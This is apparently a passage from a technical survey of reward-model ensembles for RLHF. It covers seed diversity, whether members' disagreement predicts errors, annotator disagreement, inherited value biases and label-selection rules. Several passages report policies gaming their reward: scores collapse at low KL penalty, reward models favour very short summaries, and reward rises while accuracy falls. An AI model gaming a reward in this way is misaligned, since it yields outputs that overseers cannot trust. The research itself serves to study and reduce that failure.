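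They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 225 reward models. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries of news articles that are consistent with the source. For the news task, they trained the reward models on labels for whether one text follows from another, instead of on comparisons. A pretrain ensemble combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and a finetune ensemble combined five built on the same pretrained model.

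As with summaries, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out dialogue, averaging 69.2 ± 0.6% at 3 billion parameters. They differed much more when choosing the best of many responses. The table shows how often two reward models made the same choice from 64 summaries or 32 replies, and how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. A separate reward model built on the largest T5 judged which response was better, and both ensembles averaged their members' scores.

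| Task and reward model size | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining | Win rate, single model | Win rate, finetune ensemble | Win rate, pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 59% | 30% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 55% | 26% | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 43% | 26% | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 55% | 32% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
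| Dialogue, 770M | 51% | 32% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 47% | 35% | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble had the highest win rate in every row, and reward models with different pretraining seeds always agreed less often than those that shared a pretrained model. The gap in agreement narrowed for the largest models, from 29 percentage points to 17 on summaries and from 23 to 12 on dialogue, mainly because reward models that shared a pretrained model also agreed less often at that size. The pretrain ensemble's advantage in win rate did not shrink in the same way. Three model sizes are too few to predict results for the much larger models that developers use now.

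The scores that reward models gave to one another's choices show how much of a model's error comes from its pretraining. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average reward of 2.88. Models built on the same pretrained network gave those choices an average of 2.63, and models built on other pretrained networks gave them 2.35. If 2.35 is treated as the fair value, the first model overrated its choices by 0.53, and the models that shared its pretraining overrated them by 0.28, about half as much. This shared error would be hard to detect with a finetune ensemble. The fair value is only an estimate, because the models built on other networks may also share errors with the first model.

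In the table, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds, 3.85 billion parameters in total, reached 85.0% on summaries, about the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model at 85.3%. On dialogue, the five smaller models did slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%. A developer who only wants better summaries may therefore do just as well with one larger reward model. However, a single model provides no disagreement to help decide which comparisons to label.

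The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, to judge the results from the largest reward models. By its ratings, the pretrain ensemble was significantly better than the finetune ensemble on summaries, but there was no significant difference between them on dialogue. Single reward models were significantly worse on both tasks.

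### Results from reinforcement learning

RLHF exploits errors in the reward more than best-of-n does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with a low KL penalty, again using the mean of the members' scores. The next table gives these policies' average reward from the judge, the same T5 reward model as in the previous table. Rewards are comparable only within a task.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
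|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (λ = 0.025), 220M | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Dialogue (λ = 0.025), 770M | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| Dialogue (λ = 0.025), 3B | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| Summaries (λ = 0.01), 220M | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Summaries (λ = 0.01), 770M | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Summaries (λ = 0.01), 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Varying the pretraining seed made a large difference with the smallest reward models. In dialogue, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the judge's reward from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with a finetune ensemble, a clear case of reward hacking. With a pretrain ensemble, the reward fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

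With the largest reward models, most of the improvement over a single model came from using an ensemble of either kind. On summaries, the finetune ensemble scored slightly higher than the pretrain ensemble at two higher values of λ, with 2.09 against 2.00 at λ = 0.03 and 1.07 against 0.96 at λ = 0.1. These comparisons are incomplete because policies trained with the same λ can end up at different distances from the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence, using the median of the members' scores, and found that pretrain ensembles consistently gave a better trade-off. The choice of approach hardly mattered when the KL penalty was strong. In dialogue with λ = 0.3, all three approaches gave a reward of about 0.76 at the largest size.

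On the factuality task, both ensembles were slightly better than a single reward model and differed little from each other. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimizing only for factual consistency led every reward model to favor the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries, which contain little that could be wrong. If so, all the ensemble members shared the error regardless of pretraining seed.

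### Whether the extra disagreement is useful

A developer might call the extra disagreement from pretraining seeds useful because there is more of it, because it predicts more accurately where the ensemble is wrong, because it helps choose comparisons whose labels improve the reward model more, or because it leads to better policies. Eisenstein and colleagues show that there is more disagreement and, in most of their tests, that the policies are better.

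The better policies are only indirect evidence that disagreement is a good warning signal, because the results in both tables come from averaging the members' scores, which does not use their spread. In the model at the start of this section, a lower ρ makes the average more accurate and also increases the variance between members. The results are consistent with a lower ρ for pretrain ensembles, but a developer buying labels needs to know whether the members disagree most on the comparisons that the ensemble gets wrong. More disagreement does not ensure this, since random noise in the weights would also increase disagreement.

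To test how well disagreement predicts errors, researchers would need response pairs with reliable labels from outside the training data, ideally generated by a policy after RLHF. For each type of ensemble, they could repeatedly draw one pair that the ensemble gets wrong and one that it gets right, and record how often the wrong one has higher disagreement. A result of 50% would mean that disagreement predicts errors no better than chance. To test how well disagreement selects comparisons to label, they could use each ensemble to choose 5,000 comparisons from the same pool, train new reward models on each batch, and compare their accuracy.

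Eisenstein and colleagues ran neither test, but they released all 15 pretrained models, so other researchers could run both without pretraining their own. Gleave and Irving studied the selection of comparisons, but their ensemble members shared one pretrained model, which they suspected limited their results. *RewardUQ* reports rates of confident errors, which is closer to a test of error prediction, but its LoRA and head ensembles also start from a shared model.

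More recent work on pretraining seeds gives some reason to expect that they still matter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter language models on 200 million tokens, varying the starting weights, the order of the data, or both. Averaging models that differed in only one of these gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and data order helped slightly more than starting weights. The paper measured how well the models predicted text and did not involve reward models, so it is uncertain whether the same holds for predicting preferences.

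*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in starting weights and data order, then fine-tuned them all on the same task. Their pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but they generalized very differently after fine-tuning. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss barely helped. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, 2 were among the strongest after fine-tuning, compared with 15 of all 278. In seven models that were fine-tuned 14 times each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in models on the border between good and bad generalization.

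If reward models behave the same way, every member of a finetune ensemble could generalize badly because they all started from the same unlucky pretrained model. A pretrain ensemble would reduce that risk, but it could mix strong and weak members. Some of its disagreement would then come from the weak members' mistakes instead of from real gaps in the preference data. The developer would have to test each member after reward training, preferably on responses unlike the training pairs, because low pretraining loss would not identify the strong members.

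### What a different base family adds

Reward models pretrained with different seeds still share an architecture and a source of pretraining text. If that text leans toward certain values, every member of the ensemble may inherit the lean. Members from different base model families can also differ in the values they inherit. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how far such differences persist through identical reward training.

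Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and training settings. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of two groups of words from a dictionary developed by psychologists: agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which relate to individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friendship", which relate to relationships with others.

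The Llama reward model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward model did, and communion words lower. During training on Skywork's 77,000 comparisons, this gap was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through, and never closed. With subsets of another dataset containing between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, larger subsets left a smaller final gap, and about 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to bring the two models close together.

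Other differences persisted. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma model did, and it still differed from the Llama model after training on 106,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between publicly available Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those models used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its values.

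These differences illustrate an underdetermined reward. The comparisons presumably contain little information about whether freedom is greater than love, so the answer depends on what the base model learned earlier. More comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, so at least part of their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. Five Gemma reward models that differed only in seed might all prefer "love", and their low disagreement would wrongly suggest that the preference data determined the answer. Adding a Llama reward model to the ensemble could reveal that the data left the answer open.

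Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds, so they did not compare the gap between families with the gap between two Llama models pretrained with different seeds. The pattern's consistency across ten public reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and across 54 versions of the question, still suggests that seeds are not the main cause. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

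They also traced the pattern to the language models from which reward training starts. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of RLHF is a policy whose probability for each response is proportional to the starting policy's probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Rearranging this shows that any two language models π₁ and π₂ define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second:

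r(x, y) = c(x) + β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)),

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt and β now only sets the scale. Very unlikely words can have extreme ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted each word's log ratio by its average probability under the two models. They compared instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "freedom" than for "love", and the difference generally grew with model size. A chance effect of the seed would be unlikely to point the same way in every pairing.

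When an ensemble combines several model families, its average depends on which families the developer includes, a problem that an ensemble of seeds does not have. Four Gemma members and one Llama member would lean toward communion, and the reverse mix would lean toward agency. Neither average is a neutral estimate of what people prefer, so when the families disagree, it is better to ask people than to rely on the ensemble's combined score.

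Models from different families can also share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on grade-school math problems using judgments from four language models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability the judges gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward continued to rise. The four judges had no reward training, and one of them was the model being trained, so this result is only suggestive for ensembles of reward models. Because the reward was an average, it is also unclear whether all four judges gave the wrong solutions high scores or whether high scores from some outweighed low scores from others.

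## Testing what high disagreement means

Before relying on an ensemble's disagreement, a developer should test whether the ensemble makes more errors where its members disagree, and whether people agree on those comparisons. An ensemble that passes the first test can still mislead a developer who is buying labels, because some of its errors may be on comparisons that divide people, where more labels will not produce a clear winner.

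### Measuring errors against an oracle

Single human labels are a poor standard for counting errors. If 60% of people prefer summary A to summary B, an ensemble that gives A a probability of 0.60 is exactly right, but checking it against one person's label will count it as wrong 40% of the time.

Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by using an oracle in place of human labelers. The oracle was a reward model trained on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They trained ensembles on part of that dataset, but replaced the human labels with labels drawn at random from the oracle's probabilities. If the oracle gave summary A a 0.60 probability of being preferred, A had a 60% chance of being labeled the better summary. The oracle's probabilities were therefore the true ones. Gleave and Irving measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction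 and the oracle's, rather than against the drawn label.

They then ranked held-out comparisons by error and by disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' probabilities. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest in any of their tests. At 0.36, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variance in the error ranking (0.36 squared). If error and disagreement followed a joint normal distribution, then of two comparisons picked at random, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error about 58% of the time with 3 members and 62% with 42, compared with 50% by chance.

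The average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that summaries given a 70% chance of winning, for example, do win about 70% of the time. An ensemble can be well calibrated even if its disagreement predicts errors poorly, because calibration concerns averages over groups. Suppose an ensemble gives a probability of 70% to every comparison in a group, while the true probability is 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated on the group but wrong about every comparison. If all its members predict 70%, their disagreement is zero despite these errors.

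Gleave and Irving suspect that shared pretraining caused the weak correlation. Fine-tuning needs little data because it keeps each member close to the shared pretrained model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining, for example with dropout. They also extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough even if they all start from the same pretrained model.

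The experiment didn't test this conjecture, since it included no ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Another possible explanation is that judging summaries is a narrow task compared with open-ended conversation. The oracle also has limits. The reward models that Gleave and Irving trained on the full dataset matched human labels on only 61% to 65% of test comparisons, depending on size. The oracle also probably started from the same pretrained models as the ensembles, in which case any mistake it shared with them counted as correct.

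### Error rates from low to high variance

More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five ensemble members from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each member learned from its own set of about 10,000 comparisons, with no prompts shared between sets. The members give a probability for a pair of responses instead of a score for each response. The oracle that picked the better response in each pair was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger language model, so the test used no human labels.

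On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble's average prediction matched the oracle's choice 75.7% of the time. Formenti and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten equal groups by the variance of the members' probabilities. Accuracy fell with each successive group, from 92.0% in the lowest-variance group to 59.4% in the highest. In the highest-variance group, the members' probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 14 percentage points, compared with a median of about 5.

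Formenti and colleagues summarize the result with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Suppose an ensemble makes two errors, with variances of 0.03 and 0.01, and three correct predictions, with variances of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.002. The error has the higher variance in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They measured 0.670.

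The error rate among the selected comparisons is easier to use for someone with a fixed labeling budget. The next table shows what a developer would have found by labeling a tenth of the 37,614 comparisons, or 3,761. The ensemble made 9,155 errors in all. The paper uses the name Jensen–Shannon divergence for mutual information, defined earlier.

| How the developer selects comparisons | AUROC | Error rate among those selected | Errors found | Share of all errors |
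|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 24.3% | 915 | 10% |
| Highest mutual information | 0.654 | 39.7% | 1,493 | 16% |
| Highest variance of probabilities | 0.670 | 40.6% | 1,527 | 17% |
| Mean probability closest to 50% | 0.707 | 47.5% | 1,787 | 20% |

A developer who selects comparisons by high variance finds an error about every 2.5 labels, compared with every 4.1 when selecting at random. This is useful, but five in six errors are in comparisons the developer does not label. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, so an ensemble that was wrong on 5% of comparisons could have the same AUROC of 0.670 and be right on most of the comparisons it flagged.

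Finding a reward model's errors also doesn't necessarily improve it. Gleave and Irving saw no benefit when they chose training comparisons by disagreement.

In the last row of the table, closeness of the mean to 50% predicted errors better than any measure of spread. This weakens the case for ensembles, since even a single model can provide a similar measure. Variance may have predicted errors partly because it also depends on how close the mean is to 50%. For small spreads, the standard deviation of the probabilities is roughly p(1 − p) times the standard deviation of the margins, where p is the mean probability. If the margins have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every comparison, the probabilities have one of about 0.125 where the mean is 0.50 but only 0.024 where it is 0.95. Variance would then be highest near 50%, where a calibrated ensemble is wrong most often, even though the members'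 margins were equally spread on every comparison. The same dependence on the mean may have raised the correlations that Gleave and Irving found, because a given error in the margin also produces a larger KL divergence near 50%.

A developer can test whether ensemble disagreement helps predict errors by taking comparisons with similar mean probabilities, such as those between 0.60 and 0.70, and checking whether the ensemble is wrong more often on those with higher variance. If it isn't, the variance adds nothing to the mean as a predictor of errors. The variance could still help distinguish near ties from comparisons where evidence is missing, which the mean's closeness to 50% cannot do.

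The two studies differ too much to settle whether shared pretraining weakens the signal. Formenti and colleagues also used a single pretrained model and got a moderate signal, perhaps because separate training data made the members differ more. But they counted errors against one oracle verdict per comparison, so their errors include near ties that the oracle could have decided either way.

The test should use responses like those the reward model will have to score, which change as the policy trains. Formenti and colleagues partly tested this. They trained one language model to write answers that increase disagreement and another to write answers that reduce it, then asked the oracle about each of 1,600 resulting pairs 11 times. They set the variance threshold so that a tenth of pairs exceeded it before this training. The ensemble favored the wrong response in 29.7% of the new pairs above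 the threshold, compared with 19.4% of all the new pairs. Disagreement therefore still predicted errors, although these policies were trained to change disagreement itself, whereas RLHF trains a policy to increase reward.

### Reporting confidence and correctness together

An AUROC hides how accurate the ensemble is, and accuracy hides whether its errors come with a warning. *RewardUQ* records both by sorting predictions into four groups: confident and true, unconfident and true, confident and false, and unconfident and false. Each is reported as a share of all predictions. The format works with any cutoff for confidence, not only with the test for overlapping intervals described earlier. If the tenth with the highest variance counts as unconfident, the figures from Formenti and colleagues become:

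| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 69.7% | 20.3% |
| Unconfident | 5.9% | 4.1% |

If the developer plans to trust every comparison below the cutoff, the 20.3% is the most important figure. Lowering the cutoff would reduce it, but would also move many correct predictions into the unconfident row.

The four rates are more informative than the ranking score that *RewardUQ* calculates from them. Its appendix gives counts for two hypothetical models tested on 110 comparisons to show what one version of the score fails to distinguish. The counts are equally useful for examining the version used in the main results, shown in the last column.

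| Model | Confident, true | Unconfident, true | Confident, false | Unconfident, false | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 0.33 |
| B | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 44% | 0.63 |

Model B scores nearly twice as high as Model A with less than half the accuracy. B scores higher because it is confident on most of the predictions it gets right and on very few that it gets wrong. Low confidence is a better sign of error in B than in A, since 88% of B's unconfident predictions are false, compared with 12% of A's. The case is extreme, because reversing B's unconfident predictions would make most of them correct. But a developer choosing a reward model for RLHF would want A, and going by the score alone would lead them to choose B.

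*RewardUQ* also measures calibration. Its expected calibration error groups predictions by probability and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency. A related measure for intervals adds a penalty only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds. All four methods compared had errors below 0.01 on this interval measure for the two models examined. However, very wide intervals would also score well, because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the observed frequency. A low error therefore does not show that the intervals are narrow where the model is right and wide where it is wrong.

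### Missing evidence or divided people

Suppose an ensemble passes the test for errors. A disputed comparison may still be one where people differ, and the members' disagreement does not reveal this by itself. In principle, enough labels on a comparison that divides people should make the members agree. If a share q of annotators prefers A, the average loss for a member with margin m is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

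The slope of the loss is σ(m) − q, where m is the reward margin between two responses and q is the share of labels that favor the first. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) = q, which is a margin of 0 when labels are evenly split. Given enough labels on similar comparisons, every member's margin moves toward 0 and they all predict 50%. Low disagreement is then correct, as in the near tie described earlier. High disagreement means that the members have not converged on a share, and the true share could be 50% or 95%.

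Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes it hard to test whether high ensemble disagreement marks pairs on which people disagree. For example, 100 comparisons between a formal and a chatty answer, each labeled by one person, might have 60 labels for the formal answer. This could happen because 60% of people prefer the formal answer on every pair, or because everyone prefers it on 60 of the pairs, such as those about legal letters, and the chatty one on the other 40. A second person's label on each pair would distinguish the two cases, since two annotators would agree on about 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²) in the first case and on all of them in the second.

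### What annotators split over

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

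To find the causes, they read samples of the divided pairs by hand. The table lists the most common causes. A pair can have more than one cause, and the percentages are rough because the samples were small.

| Cause | Example or description | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
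| Unclear request | Told to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | A mistake that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Different ways of declining the same request | 20% | 0% |

Most of these splits would remain however many labels were added. But some splits come from errors that a careful expert could correct, such as when two annotators choose an answer because they missed a false claim in it. A split vote therefore does not prove that the uncertainty is aleatoric, so it helps to ask annotators for their reasons.

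Standard reward models largely miss these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, using the majority vote of the annotators' labels. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where each response had strong supporters, and 0.86 where most annotators saw a tie. The gap was therefore almost as large for divisive pairs as for pairs with an agreed winner. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote did not fix this. On MultiPref, it made a Bradley–Terry model less certain about pairs on which people agreed, but no better at identifying pairs on which they disagreed.

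They also tested whether a small gap between the two responses' scores could identify pairs that strongly divided people. For models that give each response a single score, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than guessing. A small gap means a predicted preference close to 50%, which was the best predictor of errors in the Qwen ensemble but did not identify divided pairs here. The models and data differ, but there is no reason to assume that a signal that predicts errors also predicts disagreement among people. Zhang and colleagues did not test ensemble disagreement this way.

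### Training a model to predict splits

Collecting five labels for every pair is expensive, so researchers have tried to train models that predict where people will split. These models output a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. In the main version by Zhang and colleagues, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe how annotators' opinions of it vary. It uses the difference between two responses' rewards to predict how many annotators will call the pair a tie, prefer one response slightly or prefer one significantly, and it is trained to match the recorded votes. A pair looks divisive when the means are close and the standard deviations are large.

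This version detected strong splits with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5, and flagged responses likely to get both ones and fives, did better on HelpSteer2, at 0.648. The gains are real but modest, and each test used only 500 pairs. Annotators would have been strongly divided on about 55 of the MultiPref pairs, so the standard error of an AUROC there is about 0.04. Such a model can help choose which pairs to send to several annotators, but it cannot replace them.

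Comparisons alone do not fix the size of the predicted standard deviations, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If rewards follow normal distributions, the probability that a person prefers the first response is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this unchanged. A gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives 84%, and so does a gap of 3 with a combined standard deviation of 3. A developer who reads the second model's output as a sign of greater division would be mistaken.

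Their remedy is to add two anchors, fixed levels of quality τ₁ and τ₂, and to record for each response whether it reaches each level. If a share q₁ of judgments puts a response above τ₁ and a share q₂ puts it above τ₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁, where z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂).

Let τ₁ = 0 mean "acceptable" and τ₂ = 2 mean "very good". If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 16% find it very good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so μ = 1 and s = 1. If the shares for another response are 69% and 31%, then μ is still 1, but s = 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

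Fang and colleagues combined the anchors with soft labels, which record the share of annotators who preferred a response. An ordinary reward model can also train on soft labels, but a split vote only shrinks the margin between the two responses' scores. A three-to-one vote gives a margin of 1.1, which could equally mean that the preferred response is only slightly better. On four datasets with several judgments per pair, adding anchors generally improved accuracy and calibration. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to 82.1%. The gains on a second benchmark were smaller and less consistent.

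It is less clear that the resulting standard deviations measure disagreement among people. The proof treats an anchor label as one draw from the range of opinions about a response, but in the experiments each label came from a single score by another reward model or a language model judge, and a single score doesn't show how much people disagree. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from that outside model's ability to judge quality. Comparing the predicted standard deviations with held-out votes would be a more direct test.

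Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both kinds of uncertainty at once in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model*. They trained a model, URM, that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for ratings such as helpfulness and coherence. The standard deviation is meant to capture variation in human preferences. They combined three URMs with different seeds into an ensemble, URME, and used the largest gap between the members' rewards to measure lack of knowledge.

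Lou and colleagues trained URM on ratings because a model cannot learn the standard deviation from the ordinary comparison loss when training adds random noise to each reward. They calculate that this loss gives the standard deviation no gradient. That seems to be a mistake, because the loss is convex in the margin between the two rewards, so noise raises it on average. The resulting gradient pushes the standard deviation toward zero however much annotators differ, so their conclusion still holds.

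Lou and colleagues did not find a clean separation between the two signals. They used arithmetic problems as unfamiliar data, and the members of URME disagreed more on them, as expected. But URM's predicted standard deviations, which are meant to capture human variation, rose too. People hardly ever disagree about arithmetic as a matter of taste, so the rise reflected the model's lack of knowledge. One reason may be that URM was trained on HelpSteer2, whose original release, according to Zhang and colleagues, gave only combined ratings and left out the pairs with the most disagreement. If Lou and colleagues used that release, URM's training data never showed two annotators rating the same response differently.

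Both signals still helped find errors. On 2,000 held-out prompts, Lou and colleagues found higher accuracy among responses with low uncertainty, whether they measured it by URM's standard deviations or by the gap between ensemble members. A developer who only wants to discard unreliable rewards may not need to know which kind of uncertainty made them unreliable. Someone buying labels does need to know, and asking several people is a more reliable way to find out than using any current model's output.

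### A check with four cells

A developer can find out what disagreement means in a particular ensemble by collecting several labels on a small sample. The steps are:

1. Generate pairs of responses from the current policy, and flag those above the disagreement threshold.
2. Draw 200 flagged and 200 unflagged pairs at random, and mix them so that annotators cannot tell which are which.
3. Have five people label each pair independently and give a short reason. This takes 2,000 labels.
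4. Count a pair as split if at least two of the five dissent from the majority.
5. Cross-tabulate the ensemble's disagreement with the annotators' votes, keeping the ensemble's mean probability for each pair.

Five votes per pair are enough to compare groups of pairs but not to classify every pair correctly. If people are evenly divided on a set of pairs, five voters will split 5–0 or 4–1 on 37.5% of them. If everyone shares a preference but votes against it by mistake 10% of the time, about 8% of pairs will split 3–2. Under these assumptions, if 30% of the pairs in a group split 3–2, people are evenly divided on about 40% of that group. With 200 pairs in a group, the standard error of the observed share of 3–2 splits is at most 3.5 percentage points.

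| | Annotators agree | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|
| **Members disagree** | Evidence is missing: label more pairs of this type | The members have not learned the split: train on vote shares and look for its cause |
| **Members agree** | Trust the reward if the majority matches the ensemble's mean; otherwise, treat the pair as a shared error | Leave the labels alone if the mean is near 50%; otherwise, replace majority labels with vote shares |

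The top left cell contains the pairs that the signal is meant to identify. People have a clear preference between the two responses, but the ensemble members disagree about which is better, so new labels should reduce the disagreement. If 140 of the 200 flagged pairs fall in this cell, most of a labeling budget spent on flagged pairs will produce useful evidence, and one label per pair will usually be enough.

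If 150 flagged pairs instead fall in the top right cell, one more label for each pair will mostly depend on which annotator gives it. The developer should train on the share of votes for each response, which should move the ensemble members toward the same probability. Any further step depends on the annotators' reasons. If the request was unclear, the policy can learn to ask a clarifying question or answer both readings. If annotators split over length or format, the developer can choose a default or let users set their own. If some annotators missed an error, the developer should replace the vote with an expert's label.

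For pairs in the bottom right cell, the ensemble's mean prediction matters more than its disagreement. A mean near 50% shows that the members have learned that people are split, so no information is missing and choosing between the responses is a policy decision. A mean of 90% shows that the members have all learned to favor one side despite the split. Majority labels could easily cause this mistake, and more of them would reinforce it, because they turn every three-to-two vote into a clear win. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mistake is common.

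Most pairs in the bottom left cell should need no action, but the developer should still compare the annotators' majority with the ensemble's choice. In the test by Formenti and colleagues, the ensemble was wrong on 8% of comparisons even in the tenth with the lowest variance. Only the unflagged half of the sample can reveal such errors, so a developer who wants to save money should shrink both halves instead of dropping the unflagged one.

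## Sending disputed comparisons to human labelers

In active learning, a developer chooses which comparisons to label instead of drawing them at random. In experiments with language models, choosing the comparisons on which ensemble members disagree has often worked no better than random selection. The selection rules that clearly improved policies in 2026 favored pairs of responses with a large gap in quality.

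### The labeling loop

A developer repeats the first five steps below until the labeling budget runs out.

1. **Generate candidate pairs.** The developer samples several responses to each prompt, either from the current policy or from a range of models. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used 30 public models and 64 prompts per round. Thirty responses to a prompt form 435 possible pairs.
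2. **Score them with every member.** Choosing one pair out of 16 means scoring up to 32 responses, which takes 160 passes through a language model if the ensemble has five separately fine-tuned members.
3. **Select.** A rule ranks the pairs, and the developer takes as many from the top as the round's budget allows.
4. **Label.** People compare the two responses without seeing the members' scores.
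5. **Retrain.** Every member trains on the old and new labels together, which changes the disagreement that the next round uses.
6. **Compare with random selection.** The developer runs the same loop with the same number of labels on randomly chosen pairs.

The last step tests whether selection reduces the number of labels needed. If a reward model trained on 5,000 selected labels is as accurate as one trained on 8,000 random labels, selection saves 3,000 labels, or 37.5%. This does not prove that disagreement caused the improvement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disputed responses may just be longer. Its protocol therefore adds one control group of pairs matched on length and another matched on initial reward, to separate the effect of disagreement from that of choosing hard examples. The protocol takes its labels from the ensemble's average score, so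 a developer studying human labels could use the same controls but would have to replace those labels with human ones.

### Selection rules

Suppose three members, trained with the penalty that removes offsets, score four responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and clear | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: accurate, slightly less clear | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
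| C: long and wrong | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| D: off topic | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The common selection rules choose quite different pairs from these scores. In the table, a response's upper and lower bounds are its mean score plus and minus one standard deviation.

| Rule | How it works | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident average | Take the pair whose mean probability is closest to 50% | A and B |
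| Highest variance | Take the pair on which the members' probabilities vary most | B and C |
| Double Thompson sampling | Take the favorite response of a randomly drawn member, then draw again until a different favorite comes up | A and C |
| Upper confidence bound | Take the two responses with the highest upper bounds | A and C |
| Largest optimistic gap | Pair the highest upper bound with the lowest lower bound | C and D |
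| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Pair one random member's favorite with another draw's least favorite | A and D, or sometimes C and D |

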